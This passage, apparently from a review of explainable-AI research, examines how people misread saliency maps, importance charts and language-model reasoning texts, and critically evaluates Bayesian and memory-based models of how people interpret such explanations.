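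The researchers then fitted a statistical model that estimates a curve for each possible influence and allows for the fact that some people give higher ratings than others. Colour had by far the largest effect, but several other things mattered too:

- Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight characters, and then fell. The rise probably occurred because a longer word has a larger patch of colour.
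- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Ratings crept up as people saw more sentences, and were still rising at the end.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones of the same colour.

People seem to have based their answers partly on which words they would have considered important themselves, which was not what they were asked. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter.

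The evidence for these effects is strong, but colour mattered much more. The F statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from random variation but doesn't directly measure its size, was 729 for colour, 4.2 for word length, 2.1 for repeated exposure and 1.8 for sentence length.

A second study, with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, gives a better idea of how much capital letters influence ratings. On the statistical model's scale, neighbouring ratings are about 1.7 units apart. A capital first letter added 0.41 units, or about a quarter of a rating point. Writing the whole word in capitals added 1.9 units, just over one point, although the margin of error was almost as large as the effect. The German study also confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and exposure. A third study, with 60 people and scores from a real attribution method, confirmed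 only the effect of word length.

Not all of these effects are mistakes. Nobody told participants which shade of red corresponds to a 5, so there was no correct rating, as Schuff and colleagues acknowledge. In two of the studies, a word's rating also depended on how its colour ranked within the sentence, which is a reasonable way to read colours without a key. Ratings might have risen gradually only because people were getting used to the scale. Random colours also gave participants good reason to be sceptical, because they often marked words that no good model would use. The effect of word length is harder to defend, because length has nothing to do with a word's importance and it affected ratings even when the scores were real.

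### Two corrections, and a complication

In the third study, Schuff and colleagues tested two ways to reduce these biases. Each participant saw 50 sentences with the ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with a bar chart.

The bar chart removed the effect of word length. Every word has the same space for its bar, and readers can compare the bar with the top and bottom of that space. Ratings were also about 0.4 points lower overall than with the ordinary colours.

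To correct the colours, the researchers used their statistical model to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and lightened or darkened those words to compensate. This removed the effect of repeated exposure. But it replaced the bias from word length with a different one that was just as bad, and raised ratings by about 0.7 points overall. Most of the other biases remained after both corrections.

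Corrected colours also no longer show the scores that the explanation method produced, so a reader who didn't share the average reader's biases would get the wrong impression. A bar chart shows the scores unchanged, so it is the safer choice for a bank that wants to highlight words in a loan application.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the colour of neighbouring words can also bias people's ratings, for example by making "York" seem more important when "New" is dark red. In the study, 100 people rated the importance of words in 150 sentences from Wikipedia, again with a supposed fact-checking model. The colours were random for 64 participants and came from SHAP scores for the other 36.

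When the colours were random, the effect of a neighbouring word's colour depended on whether the two words formed a common phrase, such as "New York". If they did, the rating of a moderately coloured word moved towards the colour of the word on its left, which psychologists call assimilation. If the words were unrelated, the rating moved away from the neighbour's colour, which is called contrast. For example, a pale word beside an unrelated dark one seemed even less important than it would have otherwise.

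With SHAP scores, however, the influence within a phrase came from the word on the right, which could produce either assimilation or contrast, depending on how strongly the rated word was coloured. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other. The evidence for assimilation in the random condition was also modest (p = 0.038). Neighbouring words therefore affect how people read a word's colour, but the pattern isn't stable enough for anyone to correct the colours in advance. The study again found effects of word length and repeated exposure, but sentence length made no significant difference with random colours.

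### Which sentence led to which?

Heat maps are obviously technical, but the reasoning a language model writes before its answer looks like a person thinking aloud, and readers may assume they can follow it as they would a person's. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influenced later ones.

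They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 simple mathematics problems, and divided the reasoning into sentences. To find out whether one sentence influenced a later "target" sentence, they deleted the earlier one, kept everything else before the target, and had the model write the target again. The models always chose the most likely next word, so a difference couldn't be due to random sampling. Another language model then rated the similarity of the old and new versions out of 10. They treated a rating of 2 or less as showing that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, treated 8 or more as showing that it had not, and left out anything in between.

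They turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each showed the problem and the reasoning up to the target, with four earlier sentences marked. One had influenced the target, while the other three, chosen at random, had not. Participants had to pick the sentence whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they saw how the changed version began.

The 80 participants, who all had university degrees, were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best scored 48%. People with a technical background or experience of AI did no better than the others, and spending longer on a question didn't help.

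Agreement among participants didn't reliably indicate a correct answer either. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right on 10 of them (40%). (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions.) Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek's reasoning but only 21% for Qwen's. Because 21% is below chance, participants must have been drawn to particular wrong answers instead of guessing.

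### Misreading or unfaithfulness?

Levy and colleagues conclude that people misunderstand how models use their own reasoning, but their questions show why this is hard to establish. In one, James runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The obvious choice is an earlier sentence that repeats the problem's details, including the 60 metres, but the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

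Deleting the obvious sentence made no difference, but the model could still find the 60 metres in the problem itself. The same problem arose in removal tests with the applicant who lacked both a job and a car. A reader who picks the obvious sentence is wrong about what would happen without it, but may still be right about where the number came from.

Some of the correct answers are almost impossible to guess from the text. In a problem about discounted drinking glasses, DeepSeek-R1 works out the total and then writes "Wait, is that right?" According to the test, that question depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see", 17 sentences earlier.

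Other errors were partly avoidable. One target multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get the number in Charleston. Most people chose the sentence that first mentions that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. They could have ruled it out, because the sentence just before the target repeats that fact. But the correct answer, "Seattle has 20 sheep", also repeats something from earlier in the text, so even a careful reader could not have been sure of it.

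The readers' mistakes don't show that the reasoning texts are unfaithful, although Levy and colleagues argue that a text can't serve as a faithful explanation if readers infer the wrong links between its sentences. The texts contain no claims about which sentence caused which. Readers supplied those links themselves, presumably from their experience of human reasoning. The experiment also tested only whether the next sentence changed. A model might word its next sentence differently and still reach the same answer for the same reasons, so the stated reasons may still have played a part in the answer.

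The study also doesn't show that models use language "under vastly different rules than humans", in the paper's words, because it didn't give people the same test on reasoning written by a person. They might be poor at that too. A better test of faithfulness would be to delete a fact from both the problem and the reasoning, then check whether the final answer changes. If readers who knew about both deletions still couldn't predict the result, that would be much stronger evidence of misreading. For now, the study is a good reason not to trust one's own sense of which sentence in a reasoning text determined the answer.

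### Three kinds of failure

When an explanation doesn't help people, researchers need to know why. The explanation may be wrong. It may be right, but people may misperceive what it shows. Or they may perceive it correctly but generalise wrongly to other cases.

Suppose the bank's model rejects our applicant, and the bank sends her a copy of her file with the words "unemployed" and "22" in the same dark red. If the model relied only on her age, the explanation is wrong. Researchers can use the removal tests described earlier to look for this kind of error without asking any readers.

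Suppose both items really did matter equally. She might still think her unemployment mattered more, simply because "unemployed" is a longer word and so has a larger red patch. Schuff and colleagues note that this kind of misperception can occur even when an explanation is entirely faithful. To detect it, researchers have to ask people what the explanation shows before asking what the model would do. A different display, such as a bar chart, may solve the problem.

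Finally, she may see that the two items mattered equally and conclude that having a job would have got her the loan, when the model would still have refused her because of her age. She has perceived the explanation correctly but generalised wrongly from it, much as people did when they expected a model that knew about Hume to recognise a wrongful act. People can misuse importance scores in tables in the same way. Only a question about a new case would expose the mistake. Displaying the same scores differently probably wouldn't correct it, but a counterfactual might.

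A prediction test alone can't distinguish between these failures, since each can lead to the same wrong answer. The failures can also cancel out. If a heat map exaggerates the importance of a short word and readers underrate short words, the readers may end up with roughly the right idea. Popowski and colleagues' participants likewise made many correct predictions from incorrect rules. Researchers therefore need to check the explanation against the model and ask readers what the explanation shows before asking them to predict new cases.

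A theory of interpretation that calculates people's conclusions directly from an explanation's scores assumes that people perceive those scores accurately. If they don't, its predictions could be wrong even if its account of how people reason is right.

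## Can a theory predict what people conclude from a saliency map?

Yang and colleagues' theory for saliency maps starts from belief projection and adds the assumption that people interpret a map by comparing it with the maps they would have drawn.

The researchers illustrate this with a picture that people expected the AI to label "toaster", although it had chosen "quill". Suppose, for example, that the picture shows a toaster with a long curved cord. Someone guessing the AI's label would say "toaster" herself, so she expects the AI to say the same. Then she sees that the saliency map mainly highlights the cord. She would have marked the metal body to justify "toaster" and the cord to justify "quill", because nothing else in the picture looks like a feather. She concludes that the AI probably said "quill".

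### From a map to a probability

The theory expresses this reasoning with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

Here x is the picture, e is the saliency map and c is a label. The prior, P(c | x), is the probability people give to the label before they see the map. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), is the probability that they themselves would give this map to explain choosing label c. The sum in the denominator runs over all the available labels and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

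A fully informed reader's likelihood would instead be the probability that the AI produces this map when its answer is c. The theory's reader doesn't know this probability, so she substitutes her own way of explaining. She therefore projects twice, when she guesses the label and when she reads the map. The classifier discussed earlier recognised tench by the anglers holding them. Someone who knew this would take a map that highlights the angler as good evidence for "tench", but the theory's reader would not, because she would have marked the fish.

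To calculate the likelihood, one first has to measure how much the AI's map resembles the drawn ones. Yang and colleagues use cosine similarity:

sim(e, d) = Σ eᵢdᵢ / (√Σ eᵢ² × √Σ dᵢ²)

The AI's map has the value eᵢ at pixel i, and the average of many people's drawings has the value dᵢ. The similarity is 0 if the highlighted areas don't overlap at all and 1 if the two maps have the same pattern. With four parts of the picture instead of thousands of pixels, and invented numbers, the maps might look like this:

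| Part of the picture | AI's map | Drawings for "toaster" | Drawings for "quill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Body | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cord | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI's map and the "toaster" drawings overlap only at the lever, so the numerator is 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. Dividing by 1.25 × 1.17 gives a similarity of about 0.3. The map and the "quill" drawings overlap at the cord, so their similarity is 1 / (1.25 × 1) = 0.8.

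### Shepard's law of generalisation

The theory turns these similarities into probabilities using the universal law of generalisation, which the psychologist Roger Shepard published in 1987. Shepard wanted to know how far people and animals extend what they have learned about one thing to another. For example, if a bird has eaten a tasty earthworm, how strongly should it expect a slightly different-looking worm to taste good?

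Shepard first needed a measure of how different two things seem, which may not match how different they are physically. He used multidimensional scaling, which takes people's similarity judgements, or records of how often they confuse things, and places similar things close together in an abstract space. The procedure assumes that similarity falls with distance, but not how fast. Shepard found that generalisation falls roughly exponentially with distance, so each equal step reduces it by about the same proportion. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) recounts that this was true of shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colours, and that pigeons generalised between colours in the same way as people.

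Shepard's explanation for the curve, given in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990), is that the learner assumes the first thing belongs to a "consequential" region, a range of things with the same consequence, but doesn't know where the region lies or how big it is. Suppose worms differ only in length. The bird thinks the range of tasty lengths is equally likely to span 1, 2 or 4 centimetres, and that the first worm could lie anywhere within it. A worm 1 centimetre longer would then be in the range with probability 0, 1/2 or 3/4, depending on the span, for an average of 0.42. For worms 2 and 3 centimetres longer, the averages are 0.17 and 0.08. Each extra centimetre reduces the probability by 50% to 60%, which is close to exponential decay.

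Most of the evidence for the law had come from small sets of simple stimuli. Marjieh and colleagues tested it with photographs of 120 animals, 120 fruits and 120 vegetables. They used 214,200 existing similarity ratings and asked 2,406 people questions such as how likely one animal was to have an enzyme that another animal had. After they corrected for noise in the ratings, an exponential curve correlated with people's answers at 0.96 on average. It fitted the similarity ratings better than a straight line, although more flexible curves were nearly indistinguishable from it.

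That is strong support for the law, but comparing saliency maps is a rather different task. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (2001) points out that Shepard's original formulation covers only generalisation from a single thing to a single new one, where both are points in a continuous space. *Is Generalization General?* reports that people generalise differently when they learn to predict outcomes and when they learn categories. Psychological distance is also hard to pin down, as Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, note, because researchers can only infer it indirectly. Yang and colleagues don't use multidimensional scaling to infer it. They take 1 minus the cosine similarity as the distance between two maps and assume that the law applies:

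p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − sim)]

The decay rate λ is the theory's only free parameter. If it is close to 0, people ignore the map, and if it is large, small differences in similarity outweigh almost any prior.

### Toaster or quill?

Now we can finish the example. Suppose that 70% of people who see only the picture expect "toaster" and 30% expect "quill", and that the decay rate is 5:

| | Toaster | Quill |
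|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Similarity | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood | 5 × exp(−3.5) = 0.15 | 5 × exp(−1) = 1.84 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Probability after the map | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The map raises the probability of "quill" from 0.30 to 0.84. (A likelihood can exceed 1 because it is a density, and only the ratio of the two matters.)

With two labels, the whole theory reduces to one line:

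odds after the map = odds before × exp[λ(sim for quill − sim for toaster)]

The odds of "quill" start at 3 to 7, or 0.43. The difference in similarity is 0.5, so the map multiplies the odds by exp(2.5), or about 12, which gives 5.2 to 1.

In this version, the AI's map in the example has to resemble the "quill" drawings more than the "toaster" drawings by at least 0.17 before most people change their answer. Only the difference between the two resemblances matters. A map that highlights an empty corner of the kitchen resembles neither set of drawings, so according to the theory people should still expect "toaster", as if they had seen no map. One might instead expect such a map to make them suspicious.

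### The experiment

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 pictures from 30 categories and ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2016. ResNet-50 had labelled 30 of the pictures correctly and 59 wrongly. Many of the 59 came from a collection of photographs that are unusually hard for such classifiers. Each picture came with two possible labels. One was correct, and the other was ResNet-50's wrong answer or, if it had answered correctly, a label it often confuses with the correct one.

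The researchers used four groups of people. A control group of 41 saw each picture and chose the label they thought the AI had given it, and their answers supplied the prior. Another 46 did the same with a saliency map, and the theory had to predict their answers. For the drawings, 65 people marked the regions that mattered for the correct label, and 72 marked those that mattered for the incorrect one. The AI's maps came from Bayesian teaching, which for saliency maps is mathematically equivalent to the RISE method of Petsiuk and colleagues.

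The researchers chose the decay rate that minimised the theory's squared errors. When they compared the theory with rivals, they fitted it to 88 pictures, predicted the answers for the remaining one, and repeated this for every picture, so that each prediction was for a picture not used in the fitting.

Without maps, people chose the correct label 73% of the time. The table shows how often they predicted the AI's answer:

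| | AI wrong (59 pictures) | AI right (30 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| Without a map | 33% | 86% |
| With a map | 47% | 83% |
| Theory's prediction for people with a map | 45% | 84% |

The maps clearly helped people notice the AI's mistakes, although people still missed more than half of them. The theory reproduced this pattern without any information about which pictures the AI had got wrong. Across the pictures, the accuracy it predicted had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual accuracy, where 1 would mean the theory ranked every picture correctly. The researchers had registered six hypotheses in advance, and the results supported all six, but they hadn't registered this correlation.

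Maps also lowered accuracy on 33 of the 89 pictures, though some of these drops must be due to chance, because the groups were small. Overall, accuracy rose by 8 percentage points, but that average depends on how often the AI is wrong, which here was two thirds of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same maps would have lowered people's accuracy by about 1 point overall, if the 3-point drop in the right-hand column is real.

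### How much of the 0.86 comes from the prior?

The theory starts from the control group's answers to the same pictures, so it could look accurate even if it were wrong about the maps. Yang and colleagues don't report how well those answers alone would have predicted the results, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The change in accuracy between the groups had a standard deviation of 17 points, which is small compared with the differences between pictures. Together with the averages in the table and the amount of variation that they explain, this implies a correlation of about 0.8 between the two groups' accuracy. This is an ordinary correlation and the 0.86 is a rank correlation, so they aren't exactly comparable, but most of the 0.86 evidently comes from the prior.

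It is more informative to compare the theory with a prior-only model, which ignores the map and predicts that people will answer as the control group did. The prior-only model's mean squared error was 0.014 higher than the full theory's, with a margin of error from 0.004 to 0.024. The average change of 8 points and the standard deviation of 17 imply that the prior-only model's error was about 0.035, so the full theory's must have been about 0.021. This means that the prior-only model's prediction of the share of people who choose a label is typically off by about 19 percentage points, and the full theory's by about 15. Even a perfect theory would be off by around 6, because 46 people are a small sample. So the theory does predict something about the effect of maps, but much less than the correlation suggests.

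Part of that gain might arise simply because any saliency map makes people more suspicious of the AI. In an earlier experiment with the same classifier, Yang, Vong and colleagues (*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, 2021) found that maps made people less likely to choose the correct label, whether the AI was right or wrong. They suggested that maps encourage people to consider that the AI might be mistaken.

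The same thing happened in 2022. Maps moved people towards the incorrect label by 14 points when the AI was wrong and by 3 points when it was right, or about 10 points overall. A crude rule that moved every prediction 10 points towards the incorrect label, whatever the map showed, would cut the prior-only model's squared error by about 0.011, which is most of the 0.014 reduction the theory achieves. The comparison is slightly unfair to the theory, since only the rule requires knowing which label is correct. But it means the experiment gives only weak evidence that people compare maps in the way the theory describes. Researchers could get much better evidence by showing different maps of the same picture to different people. If maps merely arouse suspicion, people should give much the same answers to all of them, while the theory predicts a different answer for each.

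### What the other two comparisons show

Yang and colleagues built two more rivals by replacing one part of the theory at a time, a procedure known as ablation:

| Rival | What it changes | Extra squared error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-only | Ignores the map | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| L1-norm | Replaces cosine similarity with the sum of the differences between pixels | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Beta | Replaces exponential decay with a curve that doesn't steadily fall | 0.015 | 0.003 |

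The researchers take the L1-norm result to show that people compare maps in a psychologically natural way, by their features rather than pixel by pixel. The result is weak support for this, because they calculate cosine similarity from the same pixels. They also scaled the maps differently for the two measures, setting each map's strongest pixel to 1 for cosine similarity and making each map's pixels add up to 1 for the L1-norm. The difference in error is small, and its margin of error (0.001 to 0.010) nearly reaches zero. It may be a reason to prefer cosine similarity in practice, but it is weak evidence about how people compare maps.

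The beta model is a weak baseline. Its curve is symmetrical, so depending on its one parameter, the likelihood of a map peaks when the map half resembles people's drawings, or at both extremes, when the resemblance is perfect or absent. Hardly anyone would have proposed this as an account of how people think. The curve can also be flat, in which case the map has no effect on the model's predictions, and the model's error was almost the same as the prior-only model's. The comparison supports the claim that people favour a label more when the map looks more like their own drawing for it, but not Shepard's exponential curve in particular, since many other curves fall steadily and the researchers tested none of them.

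### Projection, or faith in the AI?

Yang and colleagues argue that people project their own judgements onto the AI. Their evidence is that the control group chose the correct label 73% of the time. Everyday objects are easy to recognise, so the correct label is usually the one people would have chosen themselves. But someone who thinks image classifiers are very accurate would also choose the correct label, without assuming that the AI sees things as she does. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the control group weren't asked what they themselves thought the pictures showed.

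The 2021 experiment, which had 631 participants, seems to offer better evidence. People in the control group predicted the AI's answer 85% of the time when it was right but only 33% of the time when it was wrong. When they could easily tell the two categories apart, they were more likely to predict the AI's correct answers and less likely to predict its mistakes, which widened the gap. Yang and colleagues consider this further evidence of projection, because people apparently assume that the AI finds the same things easy that they do.

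However, faith in the AI leads to the same result. Someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier may be certain that the AI can, but she still has to guess which label it chose. She will guess right less often than she would between a barn and a flagpole, whatever she thinks of the AI.

Questions without a correct answer can separate projection from faith. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 Americans make nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger or to risk on a bet. Participants then predicted the average choice that GPT-4o, a language model, made on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10%. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants who made different choices also made correspondingly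 different predictions about the same AI.

He and colleagues describe this with a formula:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

ρ measures how far people project their own preferences onto the AI, and r measures how well they anticipate how the AI differs from people in general. Someone with accurate beliefs would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose that people give away 30 tokens on average, the AI gives 60, ρ = 0.4 and r = 0.3. A person who would give 50 predicts 20 + 18 + 9 = 47, and one who would give 10 predicts 4 + 18 + 9 = 31. Both predictions are too low, and they differ only because the two people's own preferences differ.

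When another 300 people predicted what other people would choose, they projected their own choices about as strongly as the first group had onto GPT-4o. This fits Yang and colleagues' claim that people reason about AI systems as they do about other people. Experience with AI made no clear difference. However, participants always made their own choices first, so those choices may still have been on their minds when they predicted the AI's. Some may also have thought that their own choice was the sensible one and that a good AI would make it too.

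On factual questions, projection looks weaker. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Those who never learned the real scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points and the other person by only 0.8. When they thought they had done badly, they lowered their estimate for another person but predicted much the same score for the AI. Among participants who did learn the scores, the best-fitting statistical model treated people's views of themselves and of the AI as unrelated, though it was best only by a narrow margin. For views of other people, the best model linked them to people's views of themselves.

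These results are compatible if people project their opinions but not their ignorance. Someone who is sure that Damascus is the capital of Syria will expect an AI to say so, but someone who has no idea what the capital is may still expect the AI to know. People nearly always have an opinion about what an image of a toaster or a quill shows, so assuming that they project it is a good approximation.

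The theory uses the control group's answers directly, so its predictions hardly depend on why the group chose them. The reason would matter to researchers who wanted to do without a control group. If people simply project their own judgements onto the AI, researchers could ask them what a picture shows and use the answers as the prior. This would probably go wrong on subjects that people know little about, such as X-rays.

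### Whose drawings?

The other half of the theory depends on the drawings, which have their own problems. Yang and colleagues excluded 95 of the 160 people they recruited to draw for the correct labels, but only 8 of the 80 for the incorrect labels. They removed people whose drawings were far from the group's average, recalculated the average, and repeated this until no outliers remained. They took disagreement as a sign of carelessness because, in their pilot study, people who paid attention to the pictures had mostly marked the same regions.

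That may be true of most of the 95, but the procedure would also remove careful people with unusual views. The theory is supposed to describe how people in general read maps, and the experiment's map readers didn't have to pass this test. If many of them would have drawn something else, the average drawing misrepresents what they compared the AI's map with.

The researchers had planned an even stricter cut-off, which would have excluded 82% of people in one group and 65% in the other. They relaxed it after collecting the data and reported both versions. The change made little difference to the results, and the correlation is 0.86 either way. But both cut-offs are strict, so comparing them doesn't show what would happen if no one were excluded.

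The different instructions are a more serious concern. For the correct label, people were told simply to "enclose" the object. For the incorrect label, they were told to enclose the critical regions that they believed "the robot attended to". One group therefore outlined a toaster, while the other guessed why a robot might see a quill. Only the second task resembles the kind of explanation the theory describes, because someone explaining why a picture shows a toaster might mark just the slots rather than the whole toaster.

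As a result, the similarity to the "correct" drawings partly measures whether the AI's map covers the object. People might be using a simpler rule, judging the AI right if the map is on the object and wrong otherwise. The theory would then predict their answers fairly well even if they never imagined a drawing for "quill". Giving both groups the same instructions would be an easy way to test this.

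### The average reader

The theory predicts how a group's answers divide between two labels, and treats the group's average as one person's belief. Its predictions can be wrong even if everyone follows Bayes' rule. In the toaster example, a prior of 0.3 for "quill" could mean that everyone gives "quill" a 30% chance, or that seven people in ten are certain of "toaster" and three are certain of "quill". In the first case, the map raises everyone's belief in "quill" to 0.84. In the second, nobody changes their mind, because evidence can't sway someone who is certain, so 30% still answer "quill". The control group's answers look the same in both cases, since each person only picked a label.

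The theory also needs to link what people believe to what they answer. It predicts that if everyone gives "quill" a probability of 0.84, 84% will answer "quill", as if people chose labels at random in proportion to their beliefs. But if they all picked the likelier label, 100% would answer "quill". Perhaps the real reason some people answer "toaster" is that they noticed different things in the map or give maps less weight. *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* found that people differ in how they generalise learned fears. If readers of saliency maps differ as much, a single decay rate won't describe any of them very well.

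The average may be enough for a company choosing the best map for a million users, but a hospital that wants to know whether a particular radiologist will misread a map would have to measure her own priors and drawings.

### Beyond the 89 pictures

Predicting people's answers takes more work than observing them. Predicting the answers of 46 people for these 89 pictures required a control group and two groups who drew, a total of 178 people after exclusions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the theory's practical use, and suggest generating the drawings automatically. The effort would be worthwhile if researchers wanted to compare many kinds of saliency map on the same pictures, because they could reuse the priors and drawings. The 2022 experiment used only one kind of map, so it doesn't show whether a decay rate fitted to that kind would work for another.

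The number of labels is also an obstacle, because ResNet-50 chooses between 1,000 of them, and outside an experiment nobody tells the reader that the answer is one of two. The sum in Bayes' rule can in principle include every label, but somebody would then have to draw an explanation for each.

The theory also covers only part of what explanations are for, because it predicts only what people conclude about a picture while they can see its map. Participants in Colin and colleagues' study had to predict a classifier's answers to new pictures without maps, which requires learning that the theory's equation doesn't represent. A reader who has seen 50 maps that highlight anglers should start to expect anglers, but the theory doesn't take those maps into account when predicting how the reader will interpret the 51st.

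The theory does fit one result that its creators didn't set out to explain. In Colin and colleagues' study, maps didn't help participants with the classifier that confused two kinds of fox. Most people would mark the same ears and muzzle to justify either kind of fox. The AI's map would then resemble both sets of drawings equally, so the theory predicts that it would change nobody's mind.

No independent team appears to have repeated the 2022 experiment. A replication would test the theory much more rigorously than the original did if both drawing groups received the same instructions and some of the maps resembled neither label.

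## Can models of memory and strategy predict how people use weights and rules?

After a month with the bank's model, a loan officer has seen hundreds of its decisions, and the ones she remembers affect how she reads the next explanation. Yang and colleagues' theory of saliency maps leaves out this effect of memory. Two models from 2026 simulate a person who studies an AI's decisions about small tables of data, remembers some of them and then predicts new ones. CoAX (Cognitive-Oriented Attribution eXplanation) covers importance charts and signed attributions, while CoXAM (Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model) covers numerical weights and decision trees.

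### Four ways to read a chart

To find out what people do with explanations, Rawshan and colleagues first asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while they predicted an AI's decisions. For example, a student saw a wine's alcohol content, acidity and three other features, and guessed which of two labels the AI had given it. The researchers called the labels "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that knowing about wine would be of little use. Students guessed once without an explanation and, in some sessions, again with an importance chart or signed attributions. They then learned the AI's answer. The researchers sorted the transcripts into four strategies:

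- Sensitive features: the reader works out which features generally separate the two labels, and compares wines only on those. One student assumed that "vinegar taint" mattered and ignored the rest.
- Salient features: the reader looks at the longest bars for the wine in front of her, and recalls earlier wines with similar values for those features. The features can change from one wine to the next.
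- Attribution sum: the reader adds up the bars on each side and picks the label with the larger total. Signed attributions show which label each feature favours. With an importance chart, she has to work this out from earlier wines.
- Importance categorisation: the reader ignores the wine's actual values and looks for patterns in the bars, such as "Type 1 if vinegar taint matters more than alcohol".

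Everyone who saw signed attributions used the attribution sum. People who saw no explanation used sensitive features, as did some who found the importance chart confusing and gave up on it. The other readers of importance charts divided among the remaining three strategies.

One student thought a wine's sulphates pointed to one label but the other bars together outweighed them. The student probably misread the chart. It leaves out any feature that counts against the AI's output, so all its bars favour the same label. A reader who knew this would need to work out the direction of only one bar.

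### What a simulated reader remembers

CoAX builds on instance-based learning, a theory of how people decide from experience. *AIBL* (2026) defines an instance as a record of a situation, a decision and how well the decision turned out. People facing a new situation retrieve similar instances and combine their outcomes. According to *SpeedyIBL* (2021), how easily a person recalls an instance depends on its similarity to the current situation, how recently and how often they have encountered it, and random noise. CoAX leaves out frequency and noise, and it stores the AI's label instead of how well the decision turned out.

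When the simulated reader sees a new case, each earlier case gets a weight S:

S = exp(−αd + A), where A = −λ ln(Δt)

Here d is the distance between the two cases. Similarity falls exponentially with distance, as in Shepard's law, and α sets how quickly. A is the memory's activation, Δt is the time since the reader stored the case, and λ is the decay rate. Rawshan and colleagues fix λ at 0.5, which makes exp(A) equal to 1/√Δt, so a memory four times as old counts half as much. If A falls below a threshold ρ, the reader can't retrieve the case. The probability that she predicts a label is the total weight of the retrieved cases with that label, divided by the total weight of all retrieved cases.

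Suppose a bank officer with α = 10 and ρ = −2 has seen three files. With these invented numbers, and time in seconds, she forgets anything older than about 55 seconds:

| AI's decision on the earlier file | Distance from new file | Seconds ago | Similarity × recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0.05 | 36 | 0.607 × 0.167 = 0.101 |
| Approved | 0.15 | 16 | 0.223 × 0.250 = 0.056 |
| Approved | 0 | 100 | 1 × 0.100 = 0.100 (forgotten) |

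Her probability of answering "refused" is 0.101/0.157, or 0.64. If she had remembered the third file, which was identical to the new one, the probability would have been 0.39.

The strategies differ in the information used to calculate the distance between cases. In the sensitive features strategy, the simulated reader ranks features by the difference between their averages for the two labels, relative to how much each feature varies, and compares cases on the top few. In the salient features strategy, she compares cases on the features with the highest importance scores in the current case. In importance categorisation, she compares the importance scores themselves.

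The attribution sum has its own formula:

P(refused) = σ(ζ Σ aᵣyᵣ)

Here aᵣ is the importance of feature r, and yᵣ is +1 if the reader thinks the feature favours refusal and −1 if she thinks it favours approval. The function σ turns the total into a probability (a total of 0 gives 0.5), and ζ sets how decisively she responds.

Our 22-year-old applicant's importance chart showed 0.30 for having no job, 0.15 for the size of the loan, 0.10 for her age and 0.05 for having no car. If an officer remembers applicants with similar loans being approved, the officer mistakenly counts the loan in her favour and gets 0.30 − 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.30. With ζ at 2.8, about the average that the researchers found, the officer answers "refused" with probability 0.70. Signed attributions would have corrected the mistake and added the −0.10 for three years as a customer, giving a total of 0.50 and a probability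 of 0.80.

### Testing CoAX

Rawshan and colleagues then recruited 335 people online, after excluding another 165 who failed a comprehension check. Each person worked with one of three datasets, about wine quality, income or types of forest, and with one type of explanation or none. They did two sessions, each with 10 practice cases with feedback and 36 test cases without it. The explanation was visible for half of the test cases. Participants predicted the AI correctly this often:

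| | Wine | Income | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions visible | 84% | 86% | 95% |
| Importance chart visible | 65% | 80% | 62% |
| Trained with attributions, now hidden | 67% | 80% | 57% |
| Trained with importance charts, now hidden | 69% | 74% | 59% |
| Never saw an explanation | 61% | 68% | 58% |

The high scores in the top row are unsurprising, because signed attributions nearly give away the answer. The rows with hidden explanations are better evidence of what people learned. For these rows, Rawshan and colleagues' pairwise tests support a significant benefit from training with explanations only for importance charts on the wine data, although they write that both kinds of explanation led to significantly better predictions. On the forest data, people trained with attributions did no better than people who had never seen an explanation.

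The researchers next fitted every strategy to each participant's answers and kept the one that fitted best. For 14.2% of participants, the best fit was a model that answers at random. The others divided as follows, with ranges where the three datasets differ:

| Explanation | Attribution sum | Sensitive features | Salient features | Importance categorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions visible | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
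| Attributions hidden | 32–65% | 35–68% | 0 | 0 |
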